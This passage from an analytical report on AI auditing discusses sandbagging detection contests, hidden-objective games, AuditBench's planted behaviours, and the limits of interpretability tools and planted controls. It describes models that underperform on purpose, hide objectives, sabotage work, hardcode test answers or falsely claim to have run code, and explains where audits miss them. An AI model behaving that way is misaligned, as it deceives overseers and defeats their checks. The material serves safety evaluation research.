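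Training worked much better. The auditors trained a model on one correct solution to a task and then tested it on the rest of that task. This raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the cyber challenges, the only task on which Oak sandbagged. When the researchers tried it after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13. Training on a single demonstration therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but the size of the rise did not measure how much Oak had been underperforming.

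Some benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement, so some improvement was likely by chance alone.

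These improvements are false alarms only if the question is whether a model sandbags. Baobab's extra 10 points still count in full against a "not elicitable" claim whose budget allows such training. Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove possible sandbagging than to detect it, so they recommend that developers train on the task being evaluated. The noughts-and-crosses scores don't count against such a claim in the same way, because a model that has memorised one winning game may not know how to play.

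Taylor and colleagues stress that the contest cannot provide detection rates. They tested only ten models, five of them in an easier practice round, and had one team of auditors. The auditors identified one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 1% to 99%. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the tasks had clear right answers. The researchers who produced the result for Oak already knew that it was sandbagging.

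### Searches for hidden objectives and behaviours

Other tests concern a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The exercise included no benign models designed to test for false alarms, so it provides more evidence about sensitivity than about specificity.

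People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but software agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They had also used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less often on other models.

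A game can also test an audit that a developer already uses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. An experienced auditor, helped by an automated agent, classified all five correctly in two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Some of its roughly 2,100 transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost that evidence when it summarised and averaged them. The saboteurs did not try to hide, so the test does not show whether the audit would catch subtler ones.

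AuditBench provides the largest set of positive controls. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and made four kinds of model with each, 56 in total. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the behaviour. Averaged over the sets of tools, it found the behaviour 51% of the time in the easiest kind of model and 22% in the hardest. With a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 90%, failing to find a behaviour would lower the probability that the model has it only from 30% to 27%. AuditBench can't be used to estimate specificity, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised.

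These success rates probably understate what an auditor of M could achieve, because the agent did not know what kind of behaviour to look for. A negative-capability claim specifies the capability, so the auditor of M can look for exploits from the start.

### Whether access to internals helps

In AuditBench, the best methods did not use the models' internals. The auditing agent found 35.5% of the behaviours with ordinary chat alone, and 58% when another model generated many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations were less useful, and their effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models.

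| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to admit it | Average effect of tools that use internals, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | By copying replies that gave nothing away | 6.7 points better |
| From examples of it | By copying replies that gave nothing away | Almost no difference |
| From documents describing it | By also learning to avoid replies that confessed | 3.5 points worse |
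| From examples of it | By also learning to avoid replies that confessed | 3.8 points worse |

Access to internals could make the agent perform worse, because it had to guess correctly from the evidence and used up effort on false leads. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and puzzles. Another group of models was biased against AI regulation. For this group, features about regulation raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, and generating varied openings for the model's replies raised it to 15.

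The other tests give a different ranking. Anthropic found that its agent needed interpretability tools and searches of the training data to solve the hidden-objective game. In the sandbagging contest, before the auditors could train the models, probes gave better evidence than transcripts. On Liu and Yang's clinical networks, Astra did as well with only the network's predictions as it did with the weights. Those networks have at most 20 inputs, so an auditor can learn a great deal by varying the inputs, which is much harder with a language model.

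An auditor should therefore not assume that deeper access makes a negative finding stronger. If a developer reports that a search of M's activations found nothing, the relevant evidence is how often the same team, using the same search, finds comparable capabilities in models that have them.

### Two methods that miss the same things

Combining methods seems an easy way to raise sensitivity. Suppose two methods each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and neither finds the capability in M. If their errors are independent, both would miss a capability only 4% of the time, and a 30% prior probability that M has the capability falls to about 2%.

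But suppose that 15% of capable models have the capability in a form that neither method can detect. If each method still detects 80% of capable models overall, both will miss about 15.3% of them instead of 4%. Even if the methods' false alarms are still independent, the probability that a model has the capability after both find nothing falls only to about 7.5%, little lower than the 9% after one method finds nothing. Adding more methods that cannot detect this form would still leave at least 15% of capable models undetected.

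In the sandbagging contest, the auditors trained Oak on other tasks and, separately, trained it not to refuse requests. Neither raised its score on the cyber challenges. These two results were not independent evidence that Oak was doing its best, because both methods relied on training from outside the cyber task to change behaviour within it. Training Oak on the cyber task itself revealed the hidden ability.

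Repeating one method has the same problem. If Anthropic's agents made independent errors, ten runs that each had a 13% chance of success would include at least one success 75% of the time. Pooling many runs gave a success rate of 42%. Pooling may have lost some correct answers, which would explain part of the gap, but Anthropic also observed that the agent fixates on early hypotheses, and several agents may fixate on the same one.

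Using different tools does not guarantee independence either. Chen and colleagues checked their RNA designs with three folding programs, but all three rely on shared estimates of how strongly neighbouring bases bind, so an error in those estimates could make all three wrong. In an audit of M, a probe and an ablation study may look like separate evidence, but if both use prompts that never activate M's knowledge of exploits, both will fail for the same reason.

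The auditor can measure how often both methods miss the same cases by running them on the same positive controls. If each method misses 20 of 100 controls, independent errors would produce about 4 that both miss. If both miss 15, the auditor should use the joint rate of 15% in Bayes' theorem instead of multiplying the separate rates. This test can't detect a blind spot that none of the controls covers, so the controls need to be varied.

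### Whether planted capabilities resemble natural ones

Sensitivity measured on planted capabilities applies to M only if the method finds natural capabilities about as often as planted ones. Researchers have good reason to plant capabilities, because they need to know whether the model has the capability being tested, and they seldom know this for a natural model. But planting can make the measured sensitivity higher or lower than it would be for natural capabilities.

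Planted capabilities may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models learned one behaviour through narrow training, which changes a small and readable part of the network. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock, and Taylor and colleagues add that a model sandbagging because of its own goals or reasoning might adapt to attempts to elicit its capabilities.

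Planted capabilities may also be too hard to find. The models in the sandbagging contest had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to work it out in their written reasoning. A model that had to plan its sandbagging might reveal the plan there. Planting can also damage a model in ways that interfere with the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. The models scored only 86% as high as the original model on a test of conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's.

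Wang and colleagues retrained these models to follow the same rules with less damage. The logit lens, an interpretability method that translates a model's activations into the words they make most likely, improved most at identifying the rules in the models that regained the most general ability. In 19 other models, from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the method also worked better on models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). That paper concludes that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a planted behaviour is. Poorly made controls could therefore make a good method look insensitive.

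Some evidence carries over from planted to natural behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train only a small, random share of a model's adjustable parameters on open examples of a behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should learn to show it with fewer parameters than one that doesn't. This method distinguished five models with planted behaviours from their controls when ten prompting methods could not.

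Kane and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Nobody had planted this habit, and an earlier search had found prompts that bring it out. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of training them all. For angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which the same search had failed to elicit, training 5% produced none of the effect. These two behaviours may not be valid negative controls, since the earlier search may have missed prompts that elicit them. Kane and colleagues also studied tendencies rather than abilities and did not test the method in a realistic audit.

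An auditor who doubts that planted controls resemble M can use several kinds of control, each made by a different training method, and report the audit method's sensitivity for each kind. If the audit method detects 90% of one kind and 30% of another, the average is a poor basis for a claim about M, because nobody knows which kind M resembles.

Models whose capabilities were once underestimated can serve as positive controls. For example, GPT-4 Turbo looked poor at exploiting buffer overflows until the Naptime project got better results from it. If that model is still available, the auditor can give it to testers, who must use the same budget and procedure as for M and must not copy Naptime's solution. If they conclude that GPT-4 Turbo can't exploit buffer overflows, their similar conclusion about M deserves little weight.
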